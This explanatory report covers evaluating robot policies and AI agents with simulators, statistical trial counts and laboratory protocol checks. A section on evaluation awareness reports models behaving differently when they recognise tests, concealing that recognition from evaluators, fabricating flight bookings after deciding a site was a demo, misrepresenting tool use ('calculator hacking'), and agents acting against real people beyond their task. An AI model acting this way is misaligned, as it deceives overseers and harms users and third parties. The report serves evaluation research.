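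Jeon and colleagues instead used a vision-language model to score progress from 0 to 5. The model checked for video errors in the wrist-camera view, where they show up most, and scored progress using two fixed cameras. Across eight policies and 4,186 30-second simulated trials, the scores had a correlation of 0.989 with a leaderboard based on real trials.

Video models can also now run for much longer than 8 seconds. The simulator in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (Wang, Syed and colleagues, 2026) stays stable for over 10 minutes and handles ropes and piles of small objects, which are hard to model in a digital twin.

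### Predicting success when the robot fails

A simulator is of little use for testing if it shows a robot succeeding when the real one would fail. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested several released world models for this error. They took recordings of successful trials and altered the movements from some point onwards, for example by loosening the grip or letting go too early. They ran the altered movements to find out which ones failed. Then they gave each model the original starting images with the failing movements, and checked whether its predicted images were closer to the recorded success or to the recorded failure.

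When a real robot arm had to pick up and place a cup, the model predicted outcomes closer to success for 65 of the 71 failures (92%). The researchers had adapted the model to the scene using only successful demonstrations. In one case, the real gripper released the cup, but the model predicted it would keep holding it.

The image comparison probably exaggerates the problem. It classed the model's predictions as successes for 13 of 15 failing movements, while three human judges, who did not know which model had made each video, classed only 8 as successes by majority vote. But a simulator that shows success for about half of all failures would still be a poor basis for a safety test.

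The likely cause is the training data. Most recordings of robots are successful demonstrations, in which a competent operator does the right thing for each starting position. Let *x* be the starting situation and *a* the action, and suppose that the operator always chooses *a* = π(*x*). For any predictor *f*(*x*, *a*) of the outcome, one can define another that ignores the action:

$$h(x) = f(x, \pi(x))$$

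*h* and *f* make the same prediction on every training example, so training gives the model no reason to learn what a different action would have done. If 1,000 recordings all show a gripper closing around a cup, the prediction that the cup ends up in the gripper is always right. The model may well make the same prediction when the gripper closes two centimetres short of the cup.

Xu and colleagues prove this only for a simplified model that predicts success or failure. A real video model also has to show the arm, so it learns at least how actions move the arm. In *Beyond the Happy Path*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured models' errors separately for the gripper's motion and the object's, and compared them with a baseline that simply repeats the first frame. One model, Cosmos3 Nano, had 38% less error than the baseline for the gripper but only 3% less for the object. The best of the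 five models had 10.4% less error than the baseline for the object, and two had more. The test used simulated images, which may have been unfamiliar to the models, but the difference between gripper and object fits the explanation.

If this argument is right, showing the model several actions from the same starting point, each with its real result, should reduce the problem. Xu and colleagues continued training the cup model on 90 failed and 24 successful altered runs, together with 31 ordinary demonstrations. They then tested it on 30 failures from demonstrations kept out of training. It made success-like predictions for 10 of them, compared with 27 for a model given the same amount of extra training on the ordinary demonstrations alone.

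Simply adding failures works less well. In a simulated comparison, Xu and colleagues trained one model on 140 failures made by altering successful runs and another on 140 failures that a policy had produced by itself. The first model scored successful actions 0.124 higher than failing ones, while the second scored them 0.014 higher. The two sets of failures also differed in type and timing, so the shared starting points may not fully explain the difference.

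A repaired model can also become too pessimistic and score successes as failures, so an evaluator has to check for this error as well as for failures scored as successes. On one set of simulated tasks, the share of failures scored as successes fell from 80% to 30%, but the share of successes scored as failures rose from 31% to 38%. On another set, the model scored only 2.5% of failures as successes, but it also scored 99% of successes as failures.

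Repairing the cup model required 90 real failures. That is acceptable when the robot drops a cup, but not when it could injure someone. Zhao and colleagues instead generated failures in a physics simulator by shifting, rotating or mistiming successful grasps. Further training on these runs, with special emphasis on the areas of contact, reduced Cosmos3 Nano's object error by 28%. For videos of real failures, they measured only image quality, which improved slightly.

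World models predict too much success, whereas the Veo simulator predicted too little. These are different models, but the two errors can also occur together and partly cancel. Suppose a policy succeeds in 60 of 100 real trials. A video model turns 25 of the successes into failures by making objects vanish, and turns 15 of the 40 failures into successes. The simulated success rate is 50%, which looks cautious, even though more than a third of the real failures were simulated as successes. Choromanski and colleagues report success rates for whole policies, so readers cannot tell from those rates how many individual failures the simulator turned into successes.

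The type of failure probably also matters. Reaching for the wrong object is easy to see in a video, and both the Veo simulator and RoboWorld reproduced this mistake. Many of the failures Xu and colleagues created were small errors of grip or timing, whose effects depend on contact. A video model might therefore rank policies well when they differ in how they interpret instructions, but badly when they differ in how securely they hold a glass. This is a guess, because Xu and colleagues did not test policy rankings.

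### Language models that simulate tools

An agent that orders reagents acts by calling software tools. To test it without spending money, an evaluator can have a language model write the tools' replies. When the agent orders two litres of buffer solution, the language model returns an order number and a delivery date, but no supplier receives the order. ToolEmu (Ruan et al., 2024), an early system of this kind, puts agents in emulated situations where a mistake could leak private data or lose money.

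OpenAI has since combined simulated tools with records of real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe the method, which they call deployment simulation, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They take conversations that users had with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. Automated graders then count how often the new model misbehaves, to forecast its behaviour after release. The developer can later check this forecast against real traffic.

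Coding agents are harder to simulate, because a single task can involve hundreds of tool calls that read or change files and network services. Those files and services may have changed since the original task, and letting an unreleased agent loose on them could cause the damage that the test is supposed to predict. Williams and colleagues used about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees' work with coding agents based on GPT-5.4. They replayed the last part of each with GPT-5.5 as the agent and GPT-5.4 as the simulator of its tools. The simulator had four aids:

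- the record of the original run, so that it could give an identical call the original reply;
- the code repository as it stood at the time, in an isolated environment where it could run commands;
- a database of tool calls and replies from other conversations;
- read-only connections to network services.

To measure realism, they showed another copy of GPT-5.4 two endings to the same run, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. If the two were indistinguishable, it would wrongly pick the simulated ending half the time. The aids raised the rate of wrong picks from 11.6% to 49.5%.

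That is a large improvement, and the researchers refined the judge's instructions as well as the simulator's, which made the test harder. But it shows only that GPT-5.4 could not tell the endings apart. A stronger model might, and a judge may miss a simulator's mistakes when both run on the same model. Runs in which GPT-5.4 was also the agent provide some further support. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes the rates of misbehaviour in these runs as "just about" within the error bars of the real ones.

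### Forecasts and rare events

OpenAI has checked its forecasts against real traffic for ChatGPT conversations, but not for coding agents. The checked forecasts cover 20 types of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about tool use. The median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so if the real rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15 in 100,000. In 13 cases, the real rate of a type of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models. The simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases, while OpenAI's usual test, a set of prompts that had caused trouble before, predicted it in 7.

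Williams and colleagues found that, for GPT-5.4, the simulation was no more accurate on average than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The simulation was more accurate for 11 of the 20 types. It did better on types whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, where it was more accurate for 8 of 11, but a developer cannot know in advance which rates will change that much.

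The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for the answer. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4 and found that their largest errors came mainly from differences between the simulated and real environments, and less from changes in what users asked. They suspect the main cause was that their software for generating replies differed from the real service's, and they have since corrected this.

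Rare events are a more basic problem. OpenAI does not expect the method, as tested, to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations would have about a 10% chance of containing at least one case. Evaluators could deliberately choose riskier conversations and correct for the bias afterwards, but this would not help if the new model had abilities that the old conversations never called for.

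This limits the method's usefulness for agents whose mistakes are irreversible, since irreversible actions are rare in ordinary work. Its counts of misbehaviour, like success rates, also don't reflect severity. OpenAI therefore treats deployment simulation as a supplement to adversarial tests and targeted studies of rare risks.

### Plausible replies and correct consequences

A simulated tool can give a convincing reply and still be wrong about what an action would do. Suppose a laboratory agent deletes the database entry for a discontinued reagent, and the simulator replies that one record was deleted. In the real database, the same command would also delete every experiment linked to that reagent. A judge who compares transcripts might find nothing wrong with the simulated one, and an evaluator would record a destructive action as harmless.

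Video models have the same weakness. In *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (2026), Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues note that common video-quality metrics measure how real the images look, but not whether the simulated world responds correctly to the policy's actions.

OpenAI's four aids solve only part of this problem. A command that runs in the copied repository has real effects there, so the reply can be correct. A read-only connection can supply a system's current contents, but not the result of changing them. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the record of the original run is less useful when the new agent takes a very different path. New risks are likely to appear on such paths. Like a video model trained on demonstrations, a tool simulator has plenty of evidence about actions that people or agents have already taken and much less about other actions.

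How much this matters depends on what the evaluator wants to know. If the question is whether an agent would attempt a forbidden deletion, the simulator's replies only need to be realistic enough to bring the agent to that decision, because the evaluator is only measuring the attempt. The simulated consequences must be accurate if the evaluator also wants to know how much damage the deletion would do, or whether the agent would notice and repair it.

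One option is to run a working copy of the software. The AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea did this for most of the tools in a joint test of data leaks, which Baek, Noh and colleagues describe in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*. The agents worked with local databases, file systems and code repositories that behaved almost exactly like the real services but contained invented data. The messaging service Slack is hard to copy, so the Korean institute connected the agents to a real workspace.

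### Agents that notice the test

Even a simulator that models consequences correctly can mislead if the agent acts differently because it believes nothing is real. Evaluation awareness, an agent's recognition that it is being tested, is a fidelity problem much like a wrong friction value, because signs that a situation is artificial are part of what the policy observes and acts on.

Williams and colleagues compared real ChatGPT traffic, simulated conversations and traditional tests, all using GPT-5.2. They measured the model's awareness of being tested in three ways. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 read each transcript and judged whether it came from a test. Automated monitors searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test (a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend) and, as a third measure, for any reasoning about how others might be overseeing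 it.

| Source of transcripts | Judged to be a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT traffic | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | over 99.9% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (coding) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

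Scheming here means covertly working against the developers' intentions, and reward hacking means exploiting the way a task is scored. The traditional tests were easy to recognise from signs such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Simulated conversations begin with messages from real users, so they contain few of these signs.

The first column shows that a model can recognise a test when asked, but not that the tested model noticed the test or behaved differently as a result. The second and third columns are better evidence of what the model was considering at the time. The monitors judged that such reasoning influenced the model's decisions more in the alignment tests than in the simulated conversations.

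Experiments that change a model's awareness of being tested provide more direct evidence. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) reported that covert harmful behaviour increases when researchers remove this awareness and decreases when they add it. A model that recognises a test may therefore look safer than it is.

The joint test by Singapore and Korea produced an example of the opposite. The institutes ran three models on 12 office and personal tasks, ten times each in two separately built environments, for 720 runs in total. The agents rarely showed explicit awareness of the simulation, and did so only in the flight-booking task. In one run, the agent got a payment card error, concluded that the website was a demonstration, and looked for a test payment button. In another, the booking website would not open. The agent reasoned that this was a "demo/test environment",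 made up the reservation details and began adding the flights to the user's calendar.

A traveller who relied on that calendar would have arrived at the airport without a ticket. The agent might not have done the same with a real customer, so the run may make it look worse than it is. But real websites also break down, so a deployed agent could wrongly conclude that it was in a test while handling someone's actual money.

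Evaluators cannot rely on agents to mention their suspicions. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. The previous model identified evaluations less often (72%) but disclosed this more often (11%). Given these results, the fact that agents in the joint test rarely mentioned being tested is weak evidence that they believed their surroundings were real.

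Monitoring may also be getting harder. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several properties that allow people to monitor AI systems are weakening, based on the institute's tests of unreleased models. Monitors typically read an agent's reasoning as well as its actions, so they can miss the agent's suspicion that it is being tested if it never writes that down. If a model behaves well in a test it may have recognised, evaluators cannot tell how much of the good behaviour depends on that suspicion.

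Connecting an agent to real systems would remove many of the signs that it is being tested, but it would also bring back the danger that the simulation was meant to prevent. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a cybersecurity test in which the AI Security Institute gave agents internet access so that they would have the same tools as a real attacker. Some of the agents took sustained action against real people, beyond anything their task required. The institute paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests, tightened its controls on internet access and began to monitor evaluations as they ran.

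## How many real trials are needed, and how simulation can reduce the number

The number of real trials a developer needs depends on the claim being tested. Twenty trials per policy can show that one robot policy is far better than another, but thousands may not be enough to show that a destructive error is rare enough to accept.

### Failures that have never occurred

Suppose an agent completes *n* trials without failing. Its measured failure rate is zero, but its long-run failure rate *p* may not be. If the trials are independent, the chance of a run without failures is $(1-p)^n$. The upper limit on *p*, at 95% confidence, is the value that makes this chance 5%:

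$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

| Trials without a failure | Supported claim about the failure rate | Time at ten minutes per trial, without a break |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | below 14% | 3 hours |
| 300 | below 1% | 2 days |
| 3,000 | below 0.1% | 3 weeks |
| 30,000 | below 0.01% | 7 months |

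Even a good agent will often fail such a test. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the permitted 1%, has about a 78% chance of failing at least once in 300 trials. A test that allows one failure needs 473 trials to support the same claim.

The number of trials needed grows quickly when failures are expensive. Each time version B of the laboratory agent fails, it ruins samples worth 50,000 dollars. To match version A's average loss of 0.20 dollars per action, version B could fail no more than 4 times in a million actions. Demonstrating this would take about 750,000 trials without a failure.

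Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this calculation to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). About 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. To show with 95% confidence that the death rate for driverless cars was no higher, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test driving alone before the cars went into use.

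### Telling two policies apart

To compare two policies, an evaluator first chooses two error rates. The significance level is the chance of finding a difference when the policies are equally good, and the power is the chance of finding a difference that really exists. For true success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ with average $\bar{p}$, the number of trials per policy is approximately

$$n = \frac{\left(z_{\alpha/2}\sqrt{2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})} + z_{\beta}\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

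At 5% significance and 80% power ($z_{\alpha/2} = 1.96$, $z_\beta = 0.84$), distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes 356 trials per policy. Distinguishing 60% from 65% takes about 1,470, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of trials needed.

Robotics researchers usually run far fewer trials than they would need to reliably tell a policy that succeeds 60% of the time from one that succeeds 70% of the time. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) puts the typical number at 20 to 40. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) surveyed 13 papers on robot policies and found that 10 to 20 trials per condition was most common and that none of the papers reported confidence intervals. With 30 trials of each policy, an evaluator has only about a one-in-eight chance of detecting the difference, and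 the worse policy would do at least as well as the better one in about a quarter of comparisons.

Running both policies from the same starting conditions can reduce the number of trials needed, because the comparison then depends only on the pairs in which one policy succeeds and the other fails. The number is still large. Arkhangelskiy gives 600 to 1,500 pairs for detecting a difference of 5 points, depending on how often the policies disagree, although the formula printed in the paper yields only about 310 to 780.

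Evaluators can also learn more from each trial by recording how long success takes. In PhAIL, a robot arm moves objects from one bin to another, and Arkhangelskiy plots the share of operations each policy has finished against elapsed time. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest vertical distance between two policies' curves. In repeated samples from the data, this test reliably distinguished the policies GR00T N1.6 and ACT with 25 trials for each of four objects. Tests based only on success within 30 or 60 seconds did not reliably distinguish them even with 30 trials per object.

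A difference between two curves doesn't show which policy is better, because the answer can depend on the measure. GR00T N1.6 finished the most operations within 30 seconds, OpenPI had the highest average speed relative to a human operator, and ACT was the most likely to beat the human on a single operation. The developer should therefore choose the measure that matters before seeing the results.

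### Stopping early

Checking the results as they arrive and stopping once one policy is clearly ahead makes an ordinary significance test unreliable, because every check is another chance of a false result. If two policies are equally good and the evaluator applies a 5% test at ten evenly spaced points, the chance of wrongly finding a difference rises to about 19%.

A sequential test allows evaluators to check the results repeatedly during the trials. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) introduces one called STEP, which compares two policies by their successes and failures. The evaluator first sets an error rate and a maximum number of trials per policy. STEP spreads the permitted error evenly over the trials, so an error rate of 5% and a maximum of 50 trials allow 0.1% per step.

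A computer works out the stopping rule before the first trial. For each step, it calculates how likely each possible pair of success counts would be if the two policies were equally good, and repeats this for a range of shared success rates. It then marks as many pairs as possible as grounds for stopping, while keeping the total chance of a false result within the limit allowed up to that step. During the test, the evaluator runs each policy once per step, updates the two counts and checks whether that pair is marked. If the test reaches the maximum number of steps without reaching a marked pair, the comparison remains undecided.

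Snyder and colleagues applied STEP to completed sets of real trials to see when it would have stopped. On a towel-folding task, two versions of a policy succeeded in 56% and 92% of 50 trials, and STEP needed only 19 trials of each to detect the difference. On a spill-cleaning task, a policy succeeded 80% of the time with familiar objects and 28% with unfamiliar ones, and STEP detected the difference after 8 trials in each condition. Raising the maximum to 500 trials delayed these decisions by only a few trials, to 23 and 13.

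Small differences between policies still take many trials to detect. Two comparisons on a task of placing a carrot on a plate, with success rates of 59% against 68% and 68% against 76%, remained undecided after 100 trials per policy. If the measured rates were the true ones, the evaluator would have to allow for about 500.

On hard comparisons, STEP needs up to 32% fewer trials than earlier sequential tests. It made almost no difference on the towel task, where the two earlier tests already stopped after 17 and 20 trials.

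Ranking more policies also makes a false result more likely. Seven policies form 21 pairs, and if each comparison has a 5% chance of a false result, at least one false result is likely. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error among the comparisons. With an overall error rate of 10%, each comparison is allowed less than 0.5%, so it needs much stronger evidence.

*AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) uses the permitted error more efficiently. Once the test settles a comparison, that comparison's share of the error passes to the comparisons still open, which then need less evidence. AnyRank also chooses which policy to run next, favouring open comparisons with large shares and, within each comparison, the policy with fewer trials so far.

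A simulator can help set the initial shares by predicting which pairs will be easy to separate. A poor prediction may waste trials, but it does not increase the chance of a wrong ranking, provided the evaluator fixes the shares before the first real trial.

For four policies from RoboArena, a benchmark in which several institutions test policies on the same type of robot, AnyRank needed about half as many trials as the Bonferroni correction. With artificial data for five policies, the reduction was only 8%, from 1,683 trials to 1,554. On another towel-folding task, a video model's predictions had a correlation of 0.89 with real results, but using them only reduced the number of trials from 204 to 195.

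In a larger comparison of seven RoboArena policies, AnyRank could not separate the best five, whose average scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.46, even after 5,106 trials. The benchmark's leaderboard method, which estimates each policy's strength from head-to-head preferences, produced a complete ranking. But the policies in second to fifth place had changed order since the 2,450th trial, so a developer who chose among them by their leaderboard rank would have been relying largely on chance.

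### Correcting a simulator with paired trials

AnyRank uses simulation only to plan real trials. SureSim, which Badithela and colleagues proposed in 2025, includes simulated results in the estimate of a policy's real success rate. It applies prediction-powered inference, a statistical technique that combines many predictions with a few true measurements.

The evaluator first draws a large number of scenes from the conditions of interest and runs the policy in a simulated version of each. The evaluator then picks *n* of the scenes at random and repeats those trials on the real robot. Let $Y_i$ be the real score in scene *i*, $f_i$ the simulated score, and *N* the number of scenes with only a simulated trial. The estimate is

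$$\hat{\mu} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{n+N}\sum_{i=1}^{n+N} f_i}_{\text{average of all simulated trials}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i - f_i)}_{\text{correction from paired trials}}$$

Suppose the policy averages 0.60 in the real trials, 0.75 in the simulated trials paired with them, and 0.72 in all the simulated trials. The correction is 0.60 − 0.75 = −0.15, and the estimate is 0.72 − 0.15 = 0.57. This is lower than the real average because the scenes picked for real trials were slightly easier for the policy than the full set of simulated scenes.

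The simulator's bias cancels out. On average, the first term equals the simulated mean, and the correction equals the real mean minus the simulated mean, so their sum equals the real mean. This holds however inaccurate the simulator is, as long as the paired scenes are chosen at random from the full set. An inaccurate simulator does, however, widen the confidence interval.

Badithela and colleagues tested SureSim on a robot arm that picked up about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They made a 3D model of each object from a single photograph. To make the simulated scores steadier, they averaged each score over 20 starting positions close to the real one.

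The SureSim experiments measured how well a policy that had learned only to put a tomato on a plate handled other objects. With 60 paired trials and 700 further simulated ones, the average width of the 90% confidence interval fell from 0.187 to 0.160. An evaluator using only real trials would have needed roughly 80 for an interval that narrow, so SureSim saved about a quarter of them. For a second policy, π0, it saved a little over 20%.

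The experiment did not fully meet the condition of random selection, because the further simulated trials used objects from a separate library, which the team had filtered to resemble the real ones. In simulation, π0 averaged 0.82 on models of the real objects but 0.77 on the library objects. SureSim treats this gap as a sign that the real trials used easy objects, and lowers the estimate from the measured 0.825 to about 0.78. If the library objects are instead a harder set, the lower estimate applies to them and not to the real objects.

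SureSim did not help when π0 had to pick up objects only from the three easiest positions. π0 averaged 0.98 in the real trials, and the correlation between paired real and simulated scores was −0.05, so the simulated trials did not help predict which real trials would go badly.

### How well the simulator must predict each trial

The variance of the estimate shows how good a simulator has to be. With only real trials, the variance of the average is $\sigma_Y^2/n$, where $\sigma_Y^2$ is the variance of the real scores. With a very large number of simulated trials, the first term of SureSim's estimate has almost no uncertainty, which leaves only the correction. Its variance is

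$$\frac{\text{Var}(Y-f)}{n} = \frac{\sigma_Y^2 + \sigma_f^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_Y\sigma_f}{n}$$

where $\sigma_f^2$ is the variance of the simulated scores and *ρ* is the correlation between real and simulated scores across paired trials. Simulation helps only if this is smaller than $\sigma_Y^2/n$, which requires

$$\rho > \frac{\sigma_f}{2\sigma_Y}$$

If the real and simulated scores vary equally, simulation can reduce the number of real trials needed only when the correlation between the scores exceeds 0.5. At a correlation of exactly 0.5, even an unlimited number of simulated trials would not reduce it.

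In the experiment with the tomato policy, the variance was 0.104 for the real scores and 0.054 for the differences between real and simulated scores, so simulation helped. With π0 in the three easy positions, the variances were 0.014 and 0.029, so the correction would have roughly doubled the variance. This is a particular problem when a policy almost always succeeds, because its real scores hardly vary and the simulator's errors can easily add more variance than the simulation removes.

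A high correlation across policies does not guarantee a high correlation across trials. Hickok's digital twin ranked five policies perfectly, but for three of them the paired differences varied more than the real results did, so this correction would have made their estimates less precise.

An evaluator could give the simulator less weight by multiplying every simulated score by a factor *λ*. With the best choice, $\lambda = \rho\,\sigma_Y/\sigma_f$, the variance falls to $(1-\rho^2)\,\sigma_Y^2/n$, so any correlation helps at least a little. A correlation of 0.5 would reduce the variance by 25%. But the evaluator has to estimate *λ* from the same few paired trials. Badithela and colleagues tested a related method that estimates the correlation from the data, and its confidence intervals appeared to miss the true value more often as the team added simulated trials.

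### Simulating rare failures

Paired trials are of little help with a failure that occurs once in 10,000 trials, because a few dozen pairs will almost certainly contain none. Rare-event simulation makes the dangerous conditions more common and then corrects for having done so. The usual technique is importance sampling. If a scene *x* has probability *p*(*x*) in reality and the evaluator draws it with probability *q*(*x*) instead, each failure counts with the weight *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*). The estimated failure rate over *m* simulated trials is

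$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}[\text{failure in } x_i]\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

Suppose 1 in 1,000 of the bottles a laboratory robot handles is wet, and the robot drops 10% of wet bottles and no dry ones. The true failure rate is 1 in 10,000. An ordinary simulation of 10,000 trials would contain about one failure, too few for a useful estimate. If the evaluator makes half the simulated bottles wet, there will be about 500 failures. The evaluator then gives each failure a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimate is 500 × 0.002/10,000, or 1 in 10,000.

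This estimate is accurate only if the simulator is. If bottles are actually wet in 1 of 100 trials, the true failure rate is ten times the estimate. The estimate is also too low if the simulated gripper holds wet glass better than the real one does. More simulated trials will not reveal either mistake. If a type of failure never happens in the simulator, as with the rule violations in ManiGuard's changed clutter scenes, weighting the simulated trials cannot show how often it really happens.

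O'Kelly and colleagues used importance sampling in 2018 to estimate the safety of a self-driving policy. Badithela and colleagues, who describe this work, say that real tests remain the standard because the real range of driving conditions is hard to model. An evaluator can still check parts of the calculation in the real world. The laboratory could count how often its bottles are wet and run 100 real trials with wet bottles full of water. This would take far fewer trials than waiting for the combination to occur by chance.

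### What the formulas assume

All of these calculations assume that trials are independent and that conditions stay the same throughout the test, but both assumptions are often false for real equipment.

Suppose the laboratory robot fills four plates of 96 wells without an error. If the wells are independent, these are 384 trials, and they support a failure rate below 0.8%. But a badly calibrated pipette would spoil every well on a plate. If the wells on a plate always succeed or fail together, there have been only four trials, which support a failure rate per plate below 53%. Most cases fall between these extremes. In PhAIL, an average trial included about 4.4 successful placements, and Arkhangelskiy estimates that they provided roughly as much information as two independent placements.

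Conditions also change as a test goes on. *ArmnetBench* gives an unusually frank account of how. In *ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026), operators tested seven policies on 12 tasks with inexpensive SO-101 arms, about 30 trials for each combination and 2,518 in total. One operator could supervise three robot stations at once and spent an estimated ten seconds per trial on resetting the scene and scoring. Cheap trials of this kind make larger samples affordable, but the team lists several problems that a larger sample would not have solved:

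- A carton and some Velcro wore out during the tests, which may have changed how hard the tasks were.
- At one station, the front camera was out of line for every policy except MolmoAct2.
- Operators moved the objects between trials without recording their positions, and two trials had to go because of incorrect resets.
- There was no fixed time limit, so operators decided when a struggling robot had failed.

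A fault that affects every policy equally lowers the measured success rates but may leave the ranking intact. The misaligned camera is worse because it affected every policy except MolmoAct2. MolmoAct2 still came sixth of seven, so the fault does not explain its poor result, but the measured gap between it and the others may be too small.

Camera position alone can change which of two policies scores higher. In PhAIL, the external camera and the destination bin were sometimes on the same side of the robot and sometimes on opposite sides, where another bin partly blocked the view. GR00T N1.6 completed 58% of its work in the same-side arrangement and 36% in the opposite-side one, while OpenPI completed 51% and 45%. An evaluator who used only one arrangement could have run thousands of trials and become very confident of a ranking that was reversed in the other.

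The Toyota Research Institute used a stricter procedure in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), which compares policies trained on many tasks with policies trained on one. Evaluators set up a scene and ran every policy from it in random order before moving on to the next, so wear and changes in the light affected all the policies about equally. The evaluators did not know which policy they were running, and they used an image of the intended scene, laid over the live camera view, to put each object back in place. Other staff checked about 27% of the trials and disagreed with the recorded success or failure in 2.3% of them. Each policy had 50 real trials per task in each set of conditions, far fewer than the 356 needed to tell a 60% success rate from a 70% one.

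Randomising the order makes a comparison fair, but the test may still differ from the conditions where the robot will work. The Toyota team chose tasks hard enough for success rates near 50%, where differences between policies are easiest to see, and warns that changing the difficulty would easily raise or lower the absolute rates. The comparisons also depended on the conditions. In simulation, policies trained on many tasks and then fine-tuned clearly outperformed single-task policies on 3 of 16 tasks under normal conditions, and on 10 of 16 when the conditions differed from those in training.

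Changes that look minor to a person can greatly affect a policy's success rate. *Beyond Binary Success* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested policies in simulation on grasping a specified part of an object. The best policy succeeded 80% of the time in normal light and 15% under a severe change of lighting. More trials in normal light would not have revealed this drop, because they would only have narrowed the confidence interval around 80%. Evaluators therefore have to draw their test scenes from the lighting, objects and layouts of the intended workplace, or limit their claims to the conditions they tested.

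## Checking laboratory protocols before instruments run

Protocols are worth checking before any machine moves because agents still make many mistakes in laboratory work. *Words to World* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on simulated tasks such as pipetting, dilution and measurement, and four OpenAI models averaged between 71% and 76%.

A protocol can pass through several checks between the agent's text and the instruments. *PRISM* (Hsu, Setty and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name built at Argonne National Laboratory. A scientist asks for a polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which copies a chosen stretch of DNA by repeatedly heating and cooling it. Language models plan the experiment and turn the plan into 18 robot commands. A liquid handler fills a plate, and an arm carries it to a sealer and then to a thermocycler, which heats and cools it. The arm then takes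 the plate to a machine that peels off the seal, and then to a plate reader, which measures how brightly a dye glows in each well.

| Check | Question | An error it can catch | An error it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | Is every command complete and correctly named? | A transfer with no volume | A complete command at the wrong point in the sequence |
| Physical limits | Is every value within the equipment's range? | 500 microlitres for a well that holds 200 | 20 microlitres where the recipe needs 2 |
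| Simulated execution | Can the machines carry out the commands in this order? | A plate pushed into a closed thermocycler | An enzyme that has lost its activity |
| Permission | May this agent do this now? | A run on an instrument that someone else is using | An approved experiment that makes no scientific sense |
| Live monitoring | Is the equipment behaving as expected? | A gripper that meets unexpected resistance | A fault that no sensor reports |

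### Format and physical limits

In PRISM, the laboratory's control software checks that each command has all its fields, names a robot the laboratory owns, and specifies an action that robot can perform. These checks are quick and need no model of the room.

*PUDA* (Ren, Tan and colleagues, 2026) also restricts which commands exist. For each instrument, an engineer writes a driver, a small program whose methods each do one thing, such as dispensing a volume or moving to a position. Once someone has reviewed these methods, they become the only commands an agent can use. Before sending a command, PUDA checks its name and inputs, and checks that each value is within its allowed range. An agent may help improve a driver between experiments but cannot rewrite one during a run.

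An agent that can only choose from reviewed methods cannot invent a dangerous low-level instruction, but it can still put safe methods in a dangerous order. A wrong limit in a driver would also affect every agent that uses that driver. Several laboratories already use PUDA for sample handling, materials synthesis and device measurement, but Ren and colleagues do not report how many faulty commands its checks have stopped.

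### Simulated runs

Hsu and colleagues built a physics-based digital twin of their laboratory from manufacturers' design files. The same control software runs the twin and the real instruments, except for the modules that communicate with the robots. The twin reports unexpected collisions, attempts to pick up a plate that is not there, and positions an arm cannot reach.

Six language models each translated the same PCR plan into robot commands. Only GPT-5 produced a correct sequence on the first run. The other five omitted the commands to open the thermocycler and the plate reader before inserting the plate. PRISM sent a description of each simulated error back to the model for correction. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected both omissions after a single error message and passed on the second run. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash corrected only the omission named in the message,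 so they needed three runs.

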